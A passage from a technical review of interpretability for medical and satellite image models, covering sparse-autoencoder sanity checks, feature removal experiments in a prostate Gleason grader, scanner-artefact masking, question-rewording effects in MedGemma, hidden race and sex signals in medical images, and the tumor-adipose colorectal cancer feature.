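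| T cells | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| B cells | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Both kinds of model also followed fat cells and ovarian cancer well, as expected for tissue that is easy to see. The everyday-image models followed T and B cells about as well as the pathology models did, even though these cells are small. No model had a group that followed mast cells, another type of immune cell.

How cells are arranged may matter more than their size. BioScore suggests that many immune cells are too small and scattered to affect a whole patch's embedding much. But T and B cells often crowd together, and a general model may recognise the resulting dark, dense areas without distinguishing the cells. The supervised predictor found more information about T and B cells in the pathology models than in the general ones, so specialist training seems to have helped even where the feature groups show no advantage.

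The CT and MRI result may also depend on how Wesp and colleagues scored the features. Their score is high when a feature's top images show the same few organs, so a feature for a texture found in many organs would score badly even if it responded only to that texture. They also compared only one specialist model with one general model, and the two differ in design and training method as well as in training images. Both models' embeddings identified organs about equally well, so the specialist's embeddings contained the organ information, but its individual features separated the organs less clearly.

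The level of detail is therefore a plausible explanation, but these studies can't confirm it. A direct test would score the same models on the same slides, once for large tissue regions and once for individual cell types. Without such a test, someone choosing a model for scans has little reason to assume that a medical model will be easier to interpret.

### Where the measurements run out

Measurements can provide names only for things someone chose to measure. BioScore could not score fibroblasts or liver cells because none of the gene panels included those cells' main markers, so a feature that detected fibroblasts very well would not count toward a model's score. Immune cells make up 31 of the 52 identities, largely because the panels contain many immune genes.

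Land-cover maps have the same limit. Benson and colleagues point out that the most useful new divisions of a land-cover class would be those that no global map contains yet, so there is nothing to compare them against. A feature without a match may be a discovery, a mixture or noise, and researchers would have to visit the sites or make new measurements to find out which.

Even a close match can supply the wrong name. In the BioScore sections, marker genes for mesothelial cells, which line the body's cavities, tracked ovarian cancer. The team replaced these markers with ones for the cancer itself, and a pathologist reviewed the final maps against the slides. Gene activity reduced the experts' work but didn't replace them. Land-cover classes have a similar problem. Peat soils often occur in wetlands, so a feature that matches one will tend to match the other.

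To separate two explanations, researchers need cases where they predict different results, such as a field that changes crops or a storm that arrives after the growing season. In the laboratory, they can create such cases by knocking out a gene, as in the cell images that Donhauser and colleagues used. With tissue from patients, they mostly have to rely on statistical corrections such as BioScore's penalty, which covers only the identities in its panel. A feature that responded to swelling around plasma cells would still be counted as a plasma-cell feature if no gene in the panel marked the swelling.

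## Is a named feature real, and does the model use it?

A feature can match a crop map or a gene record closely and still have no effect on what a model predicts. Suppose someone names a feature in a prostate-grading model "cribriform glands". The name tends to suggest three things at once:

- The model learned the feature in training, so it would not turn up in an arbitrary set of directions.
- The name is right, because the feature is active on cribriform glands and on little else.
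- The model uses the feature, so the grade changes when the feature changes.

Whether a feature's name is accurate, whether the model learned the feature and whether the model uses it are separate questions. A random direction may happen to be active on cribriform glands, so that the name is accurate even though training didn't produce the feature. A model may have learned to recognise the glands but not use them when it grades. A grade may also depend on a feature named for cribriform glands that actually responds to something often found next to them. Testing a name on new images therefore can't show that the model learned the feature or uses it.

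### Did the model learn the feature?

#### Random dictionaries

A frozen random dictionary did about as well as trained ones on several tests of satellite embeddings. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made similar comparisons on language models, using three kinds of restricted autoencoder. One kept its directions random, and another kept its encoder weights random. In the third, the directions could move during training, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

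For one model, the results were as follows:

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Accuracy of the best single feature at detecting a concept | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions near a random start | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Guessing would give a detection accuracy of 0.50. The editing score measures whether swapping feature values can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others. The team also had a language model name features and use the names to predict where the features were active. The language model's accuracy was 0.90 for the trained dictionary and 0.88 for the one that stayed near its random start. The restricted autoencoders also had features for abstract ideas, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

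The trained dictionary's advantage is larger than these close scores suggest. No single restricted version matched it on everything, and fully random directions did much worse at reconstruction and editing. The version that stayed near its random start could still learn a lot. For example, if *r* is the starting direction and *f* is a real feature at right angles to it, the direction 0.8*r* + 0.6*f* satisfies the restriction and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with *f*.

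Even so, random directions did almost as well at detecting a concept with a single feature, the test most like ordinary naming. Korznikov and colleagues point out that in a dictionary of 73,728 features, some will match a concept by chance. A search for the best match in a large dictionary therefore needs a random dictionary of the same size for comparison.

They also tested whether autoencoders could recover features planted in artificial data. They packed 3,200 features into embeddings of 100 numbers, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, while the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them the most common ones. The planted features were independent of one another, unlike real ones, so the percentages may not carry over.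 Still, missing rare features is a concern in medicine, where a rare finding may be the one that matters.

The evidence on images is more limited. The team compared trained and random dictionaries for CLIP by looking at the images that activated their features. Some trained features looked clearer in two of the four layers, but many in the other two were ambiguous. The paper describes its findings as a critique of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a rejection of the method.

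#### Untrained networks

A dictionary can also find orderly features in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models and on copies of those models with random weights (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). A language model named 100 features from each autoencoder and used the names to predict where the features were active. In the larger models, the names worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. When the team replaced the input with noise, the predictions fell to near chance.

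One possible reason is that a random network passes on structure already in its input. If an input is a sparse sum of directions, *x* = *Dz*, then a random layer *W* turns it into *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*. The directions change, but the same few activations *z* still describe the input. In an image, that structure could include colours and simple textures. A feature active on dark purple patches would then be weak evidence that a model had learned any pathology. A feature for the arrangement of cells in a gland would be better evidence, but the comparison with a random network would still be necessary.

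Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the naming scores did not reflect. Features of the random networks mostly responded to one or a few words, while those in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range. They claim only that a high average score is not enough to show that sparse autoencoders work, not that the autoencoders fail on trained models. They also cite a study of chess games in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

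#### Different random seeds

If a dictionary contained the model's own basic units, training it again from a different random start should find them again. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) describes how to check this:

1. Train two autoencoders on the same embeddings with different random seeds.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity between every direction in one dictionary and every direction in the other.
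3. Pair the directions one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
4. Count a feature as shared if its similarity exceeds 0.7. The stricter version requires the encoder weights to give the same pairing and to pass the same threshold.

This threshold is far above chance, since two random directions in an embedding of 1,536 numbers typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.03. Yet Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30 per cent of the 131,000 features in a language-model dictionary were shared between seeds. TopK dictionaries were less stable than those trained with the L1 penalty. They conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a complete list of what the model uses.

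Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a more favourable interpretation in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They found that the unstable features were concentrated in small subspaces that did reappear across seeds. For example, one dictionary might cover a three-dimensional space with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while another covers the same space with (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. The highest similarity between a direction in one and a direction in the other is 0.67, so the check would find no shared features. Each unstable feature also had little effect on its own. By pooling features from several seeds, the team built more stable dictionaries that explained as much variance.

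The satellite features for fires were also more stable as a group than individually. But a feature that reappears isn't necessarily medically relevant, because a scanner's signature could reappear just as reliably.

#### A test on vision models

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) tested sparse autoencoders on three vision models and three sets of everyday photographs. A captioning model described each square of a 4 × 4 grid over each image. A language model named each feature from the captions and activations for five images, then predicted the feature's activation in each square of ten other images. The score was the correlation between predicted and true activations.

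All 27 combinations reconstructed the embeddings well, explaining 89 to 99 per cent of the variance, but their average naming scores ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43. Seven measures of quality mostly did not agree, so a dictionary that scores well on one may score poorly on another. Only three pairs of measures had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and two of those correlations ran in the opposite direction to what the theory behind sparse autoencoders predicts.

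The low naming scores partly reflect the limits of the test. The captions carried useful information, since shuffling them reduced one score from 0.35 to about zero, but they left out visual detail. In a small user study, the language model's scores correlated with people's at 0.62 (confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). Many of the dictionaries were also far from sparse, with about half of all features active at a time in the standard version and a fifth in the TopK version. The version with under 1 per cent active usually had the highest naming scores.

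These criticisms matter most to someone who wants a full inventory of what a model has learned. An auditor often needs less. If removing a few features stops a model from relying on a scanner, the result is useful even if another seed would have divided the same information differently. But the auditor has to test how removing those features changes the model's output.

### How feature removal works

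To remove a feature, researchers subtract its contribution from the embedding and run the rest of the model again:

*x*′ = *x* − *zᵢWᵢ*

Here *zᵢ* is the feature's activation and *Wᵢ* is its direction. If the next part of the system takes the activations themselves as input, researchers can set *zᵢ* to zero.

Any removal gives the model an unusual input, which may change its output for reasons unrelated to the feature's meaning. Three controls help to rule this out:

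- Remove random features that are equally numerous and equally active. The named features should have a clearly larger effect.
- Check other outputs. Removing features for one tumour pattern should mainly affect the model's predictions of that pattern.
- Repeat the removal on cases where the feature should not matter. The output should stay about the same.

A small effect doesn't prove that the model ignores a concept, because other features may carry the same information.

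### Removing named features from a Gleason grader

Zafeiriou and colleagues tested named features this way on prostate cancer. In Gleason grading, pathologists assign tumour tissue to pattern 3, 4 or 5, with 5 the most severe, and combine the patterns into a Grade Group from 1 to 5.

#### How 69 features got their names

The team first trained a dictionary of 2,048 features on 4,048 biopsy slides without labels. About 48 features were active for each patch. They then used 812 tissue samples, called cores, from the dataset of Mittmann and colleagues. Three pathologists had outlined the gland and tumour types on each core.

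For each type, a simple predictor took a weighted sum of the features and estimated what share of the three readers had marked a patch. Every feature had a gate that could shut it out of the sum, and training penalised open gates, so each predictor had to manage with few features. A feature took the name of a type if its gate ended above 0.5. Some features took more than one name, so the six sets add up to more than 69:

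| Named set | Features | AUROC against new readers | Range over seven training runs | Features linked most strongly to their own name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formed glands | 16 | 0.921 | 0.919–0.924 | 16 |
| Cribriform glands | 24 | 0.899 | 0.898–0.900 | 20 |
| Poorly formed and fused glands | 17 | 0.759 | 0.759–0.763 | 10 |
| Cords | 15 | 0.949 | 0.947–0.950 | 14 |
| Solid groups | 12 | 0.943 | 0.938–0.946 | 3 |
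| Comedonecrosis | 5 | 0.719 | 0.719–0.860 | 1 |

The AUROC measures how well a set's summed activations identify patches that at least two of three readers marked. The features being tested were named without using those readers' outlines. Three of the seven runs started from newly trained dictionaries, so the results for five of the six sets do not depend on a single random seed.

Part of this stability comes from the labels. The naming step also adjusted the dictionary, so the outlines used to name the features helped shape them. The results show that the foundation model's embeddings contain information about these tissue types, but not that the model had a separate unit for each type before the pathologists' labels were used.

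#### Other hospitals and scanners

The names remained fairly accurate on biopsies from another hospital. There, the cribriform set identified patches with cribriform glands with an AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.822 for a network trained on the full embeddings with the same outlines. The test covered only 21 patients, and the confidence interval for the cribriform set ran from 0.723 to 0.984.

The grader is a separate network that takes all 2,048 features as input. On 339 biopsies from a third source, scanned with a Leica machine, its agreement with three pathologists was between 0.75 and 0.80, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa. The pathologists' agreement with one another ranged from 0.75 to 0.84.

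Results were similar on a Grundium scanner but worse on a Hamamatsu, where agreement with the two pathologists who graded nearly all the slides fell to 0.66 and 0.63. The named features' share of total activation in tumour tissue also fell, from 38 per cent on the Leica to 31 per cent on the Hamamatsu. A comparison grader that used the original embeddings lost accuracy on the Hamamatsu scans in even more of the tests. Zafeiriou and colleagues therefore suspect that the problem arises before the dictionary, in the foundation model or the scan.

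#### What removal did

The team set the named features for each pattern to zero and counted how many patches the grader still assigned to that pattern. On all 506 test slides, the number fell by 98 per cent for pattern 3, 49 per cent for pattern 4 and 90 per cent for pattern 5. On 100 of the slides, they also removed 20 random sets of unnamed features, matched in number and in how often they were active:

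| Pattern | Features removed | Change after removing named features | Range for 20 random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | −98% | −10% to +11% |
| 4 | 34 | −54% | −8% to +12% |
| 5 | 20 | −88% | −15% to +31% |

The named set had the largest effect for every pattern. With 21 sets, that would happen by chance about 5 per cent of the time for any one pattern, so the ranking alone is modest evidence. The size of the gap between the named set and the others is much more convincing.

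The random sets were matched to the named ones on how often they were active, but they were not necessarily as strongly active or active in the same tissue. The 69 named features account for a median of 42 per cent of the activation in tumour tissue, so removing them may take away far more of the grader's input there than removing a random set would. Random sets matched on total activation in tumours would be a stricter control.

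Removing the features for well-formed glands, which belong to pattern 3, raised the number of pattern 4 patches by 52 per cent and pattern 5 patches by 19 per cent. This is some evidence that the removal did not simply damage the grader's input, which would probably have lowered those numbers too.

The comedonecrosis set shows why a large effect doesn't confirm a name. Removing its five features cut the number of patches graded as pattern 5 by 65 per cent. But only one of the five was linked more strongly to comedonecrosis than to any other type, and the set shares most of its features with the cords set. The grader depends on these features, but the experiment can't show that it depends on comedonecrosis itself, which is dead tissue inside glands.

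Conversely, the grader sometimes made poor use of information it had. On 101 cores that the team had not used for training, the named pattern 5 features identified pattern 5 tissue with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.92, depending on the pathologist. The grader received the same features but scored between 0.67 and 0.90, and it did worse than the features for five of the six pathologists. It was trained on biopsies, so it may have weighted the features in a way that suited cores less well.

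#### The other 1,979 features

The grader also takes in 1,979 unnamed features, which carry more than half of the activation in tumour tissue. Zafeiriou and colleagues kept them so that the grader would not lose evidence that the outlines didn't cover. A stricter design, the concept bottleneck, lets a model use only named concepts. Its predictions are easier to explain, but it can't use anything missing from the list.

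Unnamed features seem to matter most for pattern 4, since about half of its patches kept their grade after the removal. Pattern 4 is the broadest of the three, and one of its types, glomeruloid glands, had too few outlines for its own set.

The unnamed features also affect the model's output. One random set of 20 raised the number of pattern 5 patches by 31 per cent. A pathologist who looked only at maps of the named features would not see this influence. Some of the unnamed features could represent rare glands, the tissue around the tumour, or the scanner.

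### Suppressing a scanner's signature

In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) looked for scanner-related features in a model that predicts whether prostate cancer will return within five years. They used 8,141 tissue cores, each imaged by two different scanners. Because both images show the same tissue, any consistent difference between them must come from the scanning.

The team trained a dictionary of 3,840 features on images from both scanners, averaged each feature over a core, and fitted a linear classifier to tell the scanners apart. They ranked the features by their weight in this classifier and set the ones that most strongly indicated scanner B to zero. Then they trained a relapse predictor on images from scanner A alone and tested it on six datasets, four of which they had not used in training:

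| Test images | Original embeddings | All sparse features | 256 features masked | 3,500 features masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner A | 0.682 | 0.692 | 0.694 | 0.692 |
| Scanner B | 0.686 | 0.694 | 0.698 | 0.691 |
| Cores from another part of the prostate | 0.654 | 0.655 | 0.658 | 0.677 |
| Thinner slices | 0.605 | 0.578 | 0.578 | 0.586 |
| Thicker slices | 0.582 | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.596 |
| Longer staining | 0.617 | 0.618 | 0.620 | 0.627 |

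Masking 256 features raised AUROC by at most 0.004 over using all the sparse features, about the size of the variation between training runs. Masking 3,500 helped more on the four unfamiliar datasets, but the original embeddings still did best on thinner slices. The team also appears to have chosen 3,500, the largest number it tried, based on results from these same datasets, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

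Masking 3,500 features leaves only 340, and a predictor with fewer inputs may generalise better whichever features it loses. Masking 3,500 random features would test this, but Witte and colleagues don't report that control for relapse prediction. They tested random masking only on an index that measures whether neighbouring embeddings share an outcome or a dataset. On that index, masking scanner-related features helped consistently, while random masking made little difference until it reached about 1,000 features.

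The names are also less certain than the paired scans suggest. Many of the scanner-related features were active on the same tissue in both scans of a core, so they may respond to real structures that one scanner shows more strongly. If so, masking these features could remove biological information along with the scanner's signature.

The team masked the features before training, so the experiment shows how well a predictor can do without them, not how much an already trained predictor relied on them. PICASSO's removal of tissue folds did test reliance, because the classifier stayed the same before and after.

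### Why rewording a question changes the answer

Some medical models answer questions about an image, and their answers can depend on how the question is worded. For *PSF-Med* (2026), Sadanandan and Behzadan collected 26,850 questions about chest X-rays and 92,856 rewordings with the same meaning. Across nine models, 3 to 37 per cent of the rewordings changed the answer. To find out why, they examined 158 such cases in MedGemma 4B, using a published dictionary of 16,384 features for one of its middle layers.

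Feature 3818's activation often differed greatly between the two versions of a question. It was 280 to 386 for wordings such as "Is there evidence of X?" and at most 50 for "Can you see X?". The authors concluded that the feature responds to formal language and makes the model more reluctant to answer yes.

To test whether the feature affected the answer, they removed the change in its activation from the reworded question:

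*x*′ = *x*(reworded) − [*z*(reworded) − *z*(original)] × *W*

On average, the removal undid 45 per cent of the shift that the rewording had caused in the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", but it restored the original answer in only 23 of the 158 cases. For example, if this difference was +1 for the original question and −2 for the reworded one, undoing 45 per cent of the shift brings it to about −0.65, so the answer is still "no".

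The controls support the conclusion that the model uses the feature. In 158 cases where the answer had not changed, the same removal had almost no effect. Setting the feature to zero for every question reduced the share of questions with a changed answer from 15.6 to 10.8 per cent, while doing the same to a feature with similar activation lowered it only to 15.4 per cent. Accuracy fell from 78.2 to 76.9 per cent. Removing any one of several other features also reduced the number of changed answers, so this feature is not the only cause.

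It is less certain that the feature responds to formality, as its name implies. Sadanandan and Behzadan checked that it wasn't just responding to the word "evidence". It was strongly active for "Is there radiographic evidence of X?" but only weakly for "Any evidence of X here?". It was also strongly active for "Is cardiomegaly present?" but not for "Big heart?". However, both questions that strongly activated the feature begin with "Is", and the other two don't, so it might respond to that sentence form more than to formality. Comparing "Is the heart big?" with "Does the radiograph demonstrate cardiomegaly?" would help separate the two explanations.

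Some of the changed answers also contradict the proposed explanation. For one X-ray, the model answered no to "Does this show atelectasis?" and yes to "Is there evidence of lung collapse?", although the second question's formal wording should have made a yes less likely.

A model can also give consistent answers because it ignores the image. MedGemma 27B changed its answers less often than the smaller 4B version, but it gave the same answer 85 per cent of the time when a blank image replaced the X-ray, compared with 66 per cent for the 4B version. Removing feature 3818 from the 4B version lowered its figure to 63 per cent, so the improvement in consistency did not come from ignoring the X-ray more.

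Hospitals could get much of the benefit without looking inside the model. Rewriting every question as "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?" reduced the share with changed answers to 12.4 per cent, and combining this with the removal lowered it to 9.2 per cent.

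## What if a model relies on something no one has a word for?

Researchers can remove a feature and measure the effect even if the feature has no name. But they can't tell from a large effect whether the feature reflects disease or just the way the image was taken. They usually settle this by looking at the images. That doesn't work for some medical models, which make correct predictions from images in which experts can see no evidence for them.

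### Sex in photographs of the retina

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained models on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients. On new patients, the models predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.97 and age to within about 3.3 years. In earlier tests cited in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), ophthalmologists could not tell sex from such photographs better than chance.

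Patients' records confirm the predictions, so the photographs must contain something that correlates with sex. The strength of the signal depends on the dataset. *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that nobody had yet replicated the 0.97 result. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) reported a model trained on photographs from the UK Biobank. A later review, *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, gives that model's AUROC as 0.93 and its accuracy as 86.5 per cent, falling to 78.6 per cent on outside data. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUROC of only 0.80 with photographs from a mixed clinical population.

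Researchers have tried to locate the evidence, but this has not enabled them to describe it. According to the review, Korot and colleagues' model relied most on the fovea (the centre of sharp vision), while Munk and colleagues' model used the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Ophthalmologists routinely examine both places, so knowing the location doesn't tell them which feature the model uses.

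The 2025 study used images of eyes with diabetic retinopathy. Its models predicted sex at least as well as earlier models trained on small datasets, even though they were trained on fewer images. The team suggests that the disease may add signs of sex that healthy eyes lack, but differences between the datasets could also explain the result.

### Race in X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUROC was 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays from hospitals outside the training data, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT and 0.81 on mammograms. Radiologists generally believe that such images don't reveal a patient's race, so the team tried to find out what the models were responding to.

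| Test on chest X-rays | AUROC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index alone, no image | 0.52–0.55 |
| Diagnoses alone, no image | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together, no image | 0.64–0.65 |
| Brightest pixels clipped, to remove bone density | 0.95–0.96 |
| Noise added | 0.74–0.80 |
| Image blurred | 0.64–0.72 |
| Regions marked by heatmaps covered | 0.67 or more |
| Training data balanced for disease | 0.75 |

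The team also filtered the images. A low-pass filter keeps broad shapes and removes fine detail, while a high-pass filter does the opposite. Models trained on either kind of image still predicted race well, even when the high-pass images were so degraded that radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. Cropping did not reveal what the models relied on either. The team divided each X-ray into a 3 × 3 grid, and in most cases a model trained on a single square did almost as well as one trained on the whole image.

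The signal also remained when patients were matched on other characteristics. The AUROC stayed between 0.92 and 0.99 within groups of similar body-mass index, and was about as high among patients with no abnormal findings. Models trained on images from a single hospital or type of equipment still worked, so it is unlikely that they relied on traces left by particular scanners.

Gichoya and colleagues conclude that they could not isolate any feature responsible. But their filtering and cropping experiments involved training new models, and each new model could learn whatever evidence was left. The experiments show that information about race is spread widely through the images, but they don't show that any one model uses all of it. A model could also use body build far more effectively than the table of tests without images implies, because an X-ray shows how fat and muscle are distributed,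 while a body-mass index is a single number. A smaller training set might explain some of the drop to 0.75 after balancing for disease, but disease could also contribute more than the other tests suggest.

Heart ultrasound gave a different result. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that models could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos at more than one institution, but their race predictions were less accurate and did not transfer well. When the models appeared to recognise race, they seemed to be predicting known confounders, meaning characteristics that happened to differ between racial groups in the data.

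Gichoya and colleagues trained their models to predict race and did not test whether a diagnostic model depends on it. Their experiments therefore don't establish their claim that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes for different racial groups. Earlier studies had found that chest X-ray models miss disease more often in Black patients, and recognition of race is one possible mechanism. The failed search does undermine one proposed remedy, removing the features that encode race, because nobody can remove a feature selectively without first separating it from the rest.

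### Shortcuts that have a name

The fault in models for detecting pneumonia and COVID-19 was easier to diagnose. X-rays often carry printed letters or metal markers that differ between hospitals. In 2018, Zech and colleagues showed that a network could almost perfectly identify which hospital system an X-ray came from, and that pneumonia models often did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found in 2021 that COVID-19 models relied on similar signals.

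A model can score well by recognising which hospital an X-ray came from, without any medical knowledge. Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 X-rays, and 40 per cent of patients at the first have pneumonia but only 5 per cent at the second. A model that flags every X-ray from the first hospital would flag 400 of the 450 patients with pneumonia (89 per cent) and 600 of the 1,550 without it (39 per cent). Its AUROC would be 0.75 overall but 0.50 within either hospital.

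Once someone has noticed the marker, they can cover it, or paste it onto another hospital's X-ray, and see whether the prediction changes. Scoring the model separately on each hospital's images can reveal that it depends on the hospital even before anyone has noticed a marker, as long as the records show where each image came from. The scores don't show how the model recognises the hospital.

### From a machine-made cluster to a pathologist's score

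The tumor-adipose feature, a pattern of tumor cells next to fat that Wulczyn and colleagues found in colorectal cancer, had no name at first, but pathologists were eventually able to score it. The survival model predicted five-year survival with an AUROC of about 0.70 in two groups of patients. The amount of this pattern on a patient's slides, measured by software, had AUROCs of 0.66 and 0.68 on its own. The model also gave patches with the pattern an average risk score of 2.76, compared with 0.97 for the next highest of the 200 clusters.

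The pattern predicted survival even among patients whose tumours had all reached the same depth category. Tumour cells reach fat only after growing deep into the bowel wall, but the depth category that pathologists already record doesn't by itself explain the link to survival. Two of the five people who learned to recognise the pattern were pathologists who examine tissue. The other three don't examine tissue and did slightly better on average, so seeing the pattern doesn't take years of training.

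These patients all came from one institution in Austria. *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023) therefore tested the pattern on 258 patients in Italy. Two pathologists studied example patches, viewed the pattern at several magnifications, and practised together on other cases. Each then scored the patients independently, without knowing who had survived. They used glass slides and ordinary microscopes, so image features introduced by a scanner could not have influenced their scores.

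The pathologists agreed on 72 per cent of cases when choosing among four levels (absent, one area, several areas, widespread). They agreed on whether the pattern was widespread in 90 per cent of cases (kappa 0.69). L'Imperio and colleagues cite lower kappas, 0.23 to 0.28, for identifying an established sign, tumour growth into small vessels, on ordinary stained slides.

The table gives hazard ratios, which compare the death rate of patients with the pattern to that of patients without it, after adjusting for cancer stage. A ratio of 1.87 means the death rate is 87 per cent higher in patients with the pattern.

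| Extent of the pattern | Patients | Death from any cause (95% interval) | Death from the cancer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One area | 26 | 0.91 (0.46–1.78) | 0.62 (0.14–2.73) |
| Several areas | 31 | 1.00 (0.55–1.84) | 0.79 (0.23–2.74) |
| Widespread | 63 | 1.87 (1.23–2.85) | 2.29 (1.09–4.70) |

Only widespread involvement was linked to worse survival. In the main planned analysis, which combined the last two groups, the ratio was 1.55 for death from any cause. The result for death from the cancer was not statistically significant, but only 36 patients had died of it.

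#### Comparing it with SARIFA

Pathologists had independently named a similar pattern, SARIFA, which requires tumour cells to touch fat directly. Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024), in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, checked how well the machine-found feature matches SARIFA. All 25 of the most typical tumor-adipose patches met the SARIFA definition, as did 67 per cent of the 175 tumor-adipose patches they reviewed. None of the 125 patches without the feature did. In many of the mismatches, a thin layer of other tissue separated the tumour from the fat. In some, what looked like cancer was inflammation or nerve cells.

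Direct contact may be what matters. Among 138 patients whose tumours lacked direct contact, the 45 with the tumor-adipose feature did not have significantly worse survival, though a comparison this small could easily have missed a modest effect. The team also found that FABP4 and CD36, two genes involved in handling fat, were more active in tumours with the feature.

SARIFA now has much more evidence behind it. Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (2026), in *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, pooled seven groups totalling 5,932 patients and found a hazard ratio of 1.77 for death from the cancer (95 per cent interval 1.55 to 2.01). Agreement between readers (kappa) ranged from 0.77 to 0.92. Some of the researchers also helped develop SARIFA, and all the studies were retrospective.

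The higher agreement on SARIFA may come partly from its definition, since touching is easier to judge than being close. Krogue and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors*, found a related cluster of fat and inflammation that predicts whether a cancer has spread to the lymph nodes. But they warn that the patches in a cluster may vary too much for any precise definition to fit them all.

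### The argument for new words

The tumor-adipose feature is a good test of Hewitt and colleagues' case for coining words. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People and machines divide up the world differently. Even a concept they seem to share, such as whether a text is positive or negative, will probably differ on close inspection.
2. Understanding and controlling a machine is therefore a problem of communication, in which each side has to refer to the other's concepts.
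3. A useful reference needs the right level of detail. A full list of a network's calculations is too detailed to use, while a description of its outputs alone leaves out too much.
4. Words that survive in a language tend to have this level of detail, because people stop using words that are too narrow or too vague. Words also combine with one another, as in "houseboat".
5. A new word also reminds people to check how the machine's concept differs from the human one.

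By the same argument, researchers should also coin words for human concepts that machines lack. One objection is that better models will come to share human concepts. Hewitt and colleagues reply that machines that outperform people will probably have more concepts that people lack. Another objection is that a complete map of a network's parts would make new words unnecessary. They answer that biologists have mapped all the nerve connections of a small worm and still don't understand how its nervous system works.

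#### The proof of concept

Hewitt and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma, a language model. They added a new word to its vocabulary and trained only that word's embedding, using pairs of better and worse responses. The model therefore behaved as before whenever the word was absent.

The first word stood for keeping to a requested length. Gemma never met the length limits in the test when asked for long answers in ordinary English, but it met them much more often with the new word. The second word stood for variety. When the team asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9, it kept guessing 5 or 7, so it had only about a 20 per cent chance of finding a random target even in 100 guesses. Ten random guesses would have a 69 per cent chance. The second word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

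Both of these words teach a human concept to a machine. An unnamed image feature requires teaching a machine's concept to people, and only the third experiment went in that direction. The team trained a word on responses that Gemma itself had rated high or low, then asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense. Gemma gave answers in rich, enthusiastic language, and when asked for the opposite, it refused. On average, it rated the first kind of response 3.8 out of 5 and the second 3.2. Readers could get some idea of the word's meaning from these answers, but the team did not test whether people could learn to apply it.

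#### Does the argument hold for images?

Hewitt and colleagues accept that a new word must refer to something people can learn. As evidence that people can learn concepts from a model, they cite an experiment in which four top chess grandmasters did so from the chess program AlphaZero. The tumor-adipose feature is also something people can learn.

Models can detect a patient's race from an X-ray, but so far radiologists cannot see what the models are using. Someone could coin a word for it, but radiologists would have to run the model to know when the word applied, so it would only be another name for the model's output. Its one benefit would be to stop people from assuming that the model responds to bone density or body build. Coining a word to help people communicate makes sense only after someone has found examples from which people can learn it.

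### Can sparse autoencoders find the unknown?

In open-ended discovery, researchers search a model for concepts that nobody has specified. The results are hard to evaluate because there are no labels to check an unknown concept against. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Stevens, Beattie and colleagues (2025) therefore tested the approach on known concepts. They trained a dictionary of features without using the labels, then checked whether the features matched the labeled concepts.

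They trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on patch embeddings from DINOv3. For everyday scenes, they used 150 object classes that people had outlined in images. For each class, they picked the single feature that best predicted it on one set of images, then scored that feature on another set by average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. They counted a class as rediscovered if the score was at least 0.3.

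| Method | Everyday classes rediscovered |
|---|---|
| Grouping patches into 16,384 clusters | 2.6% |
| PCA | 7.9% |
| Standard sparse autoencoder | 41.7% |
| Matryoshka sparse autoencoder | 45.0% |

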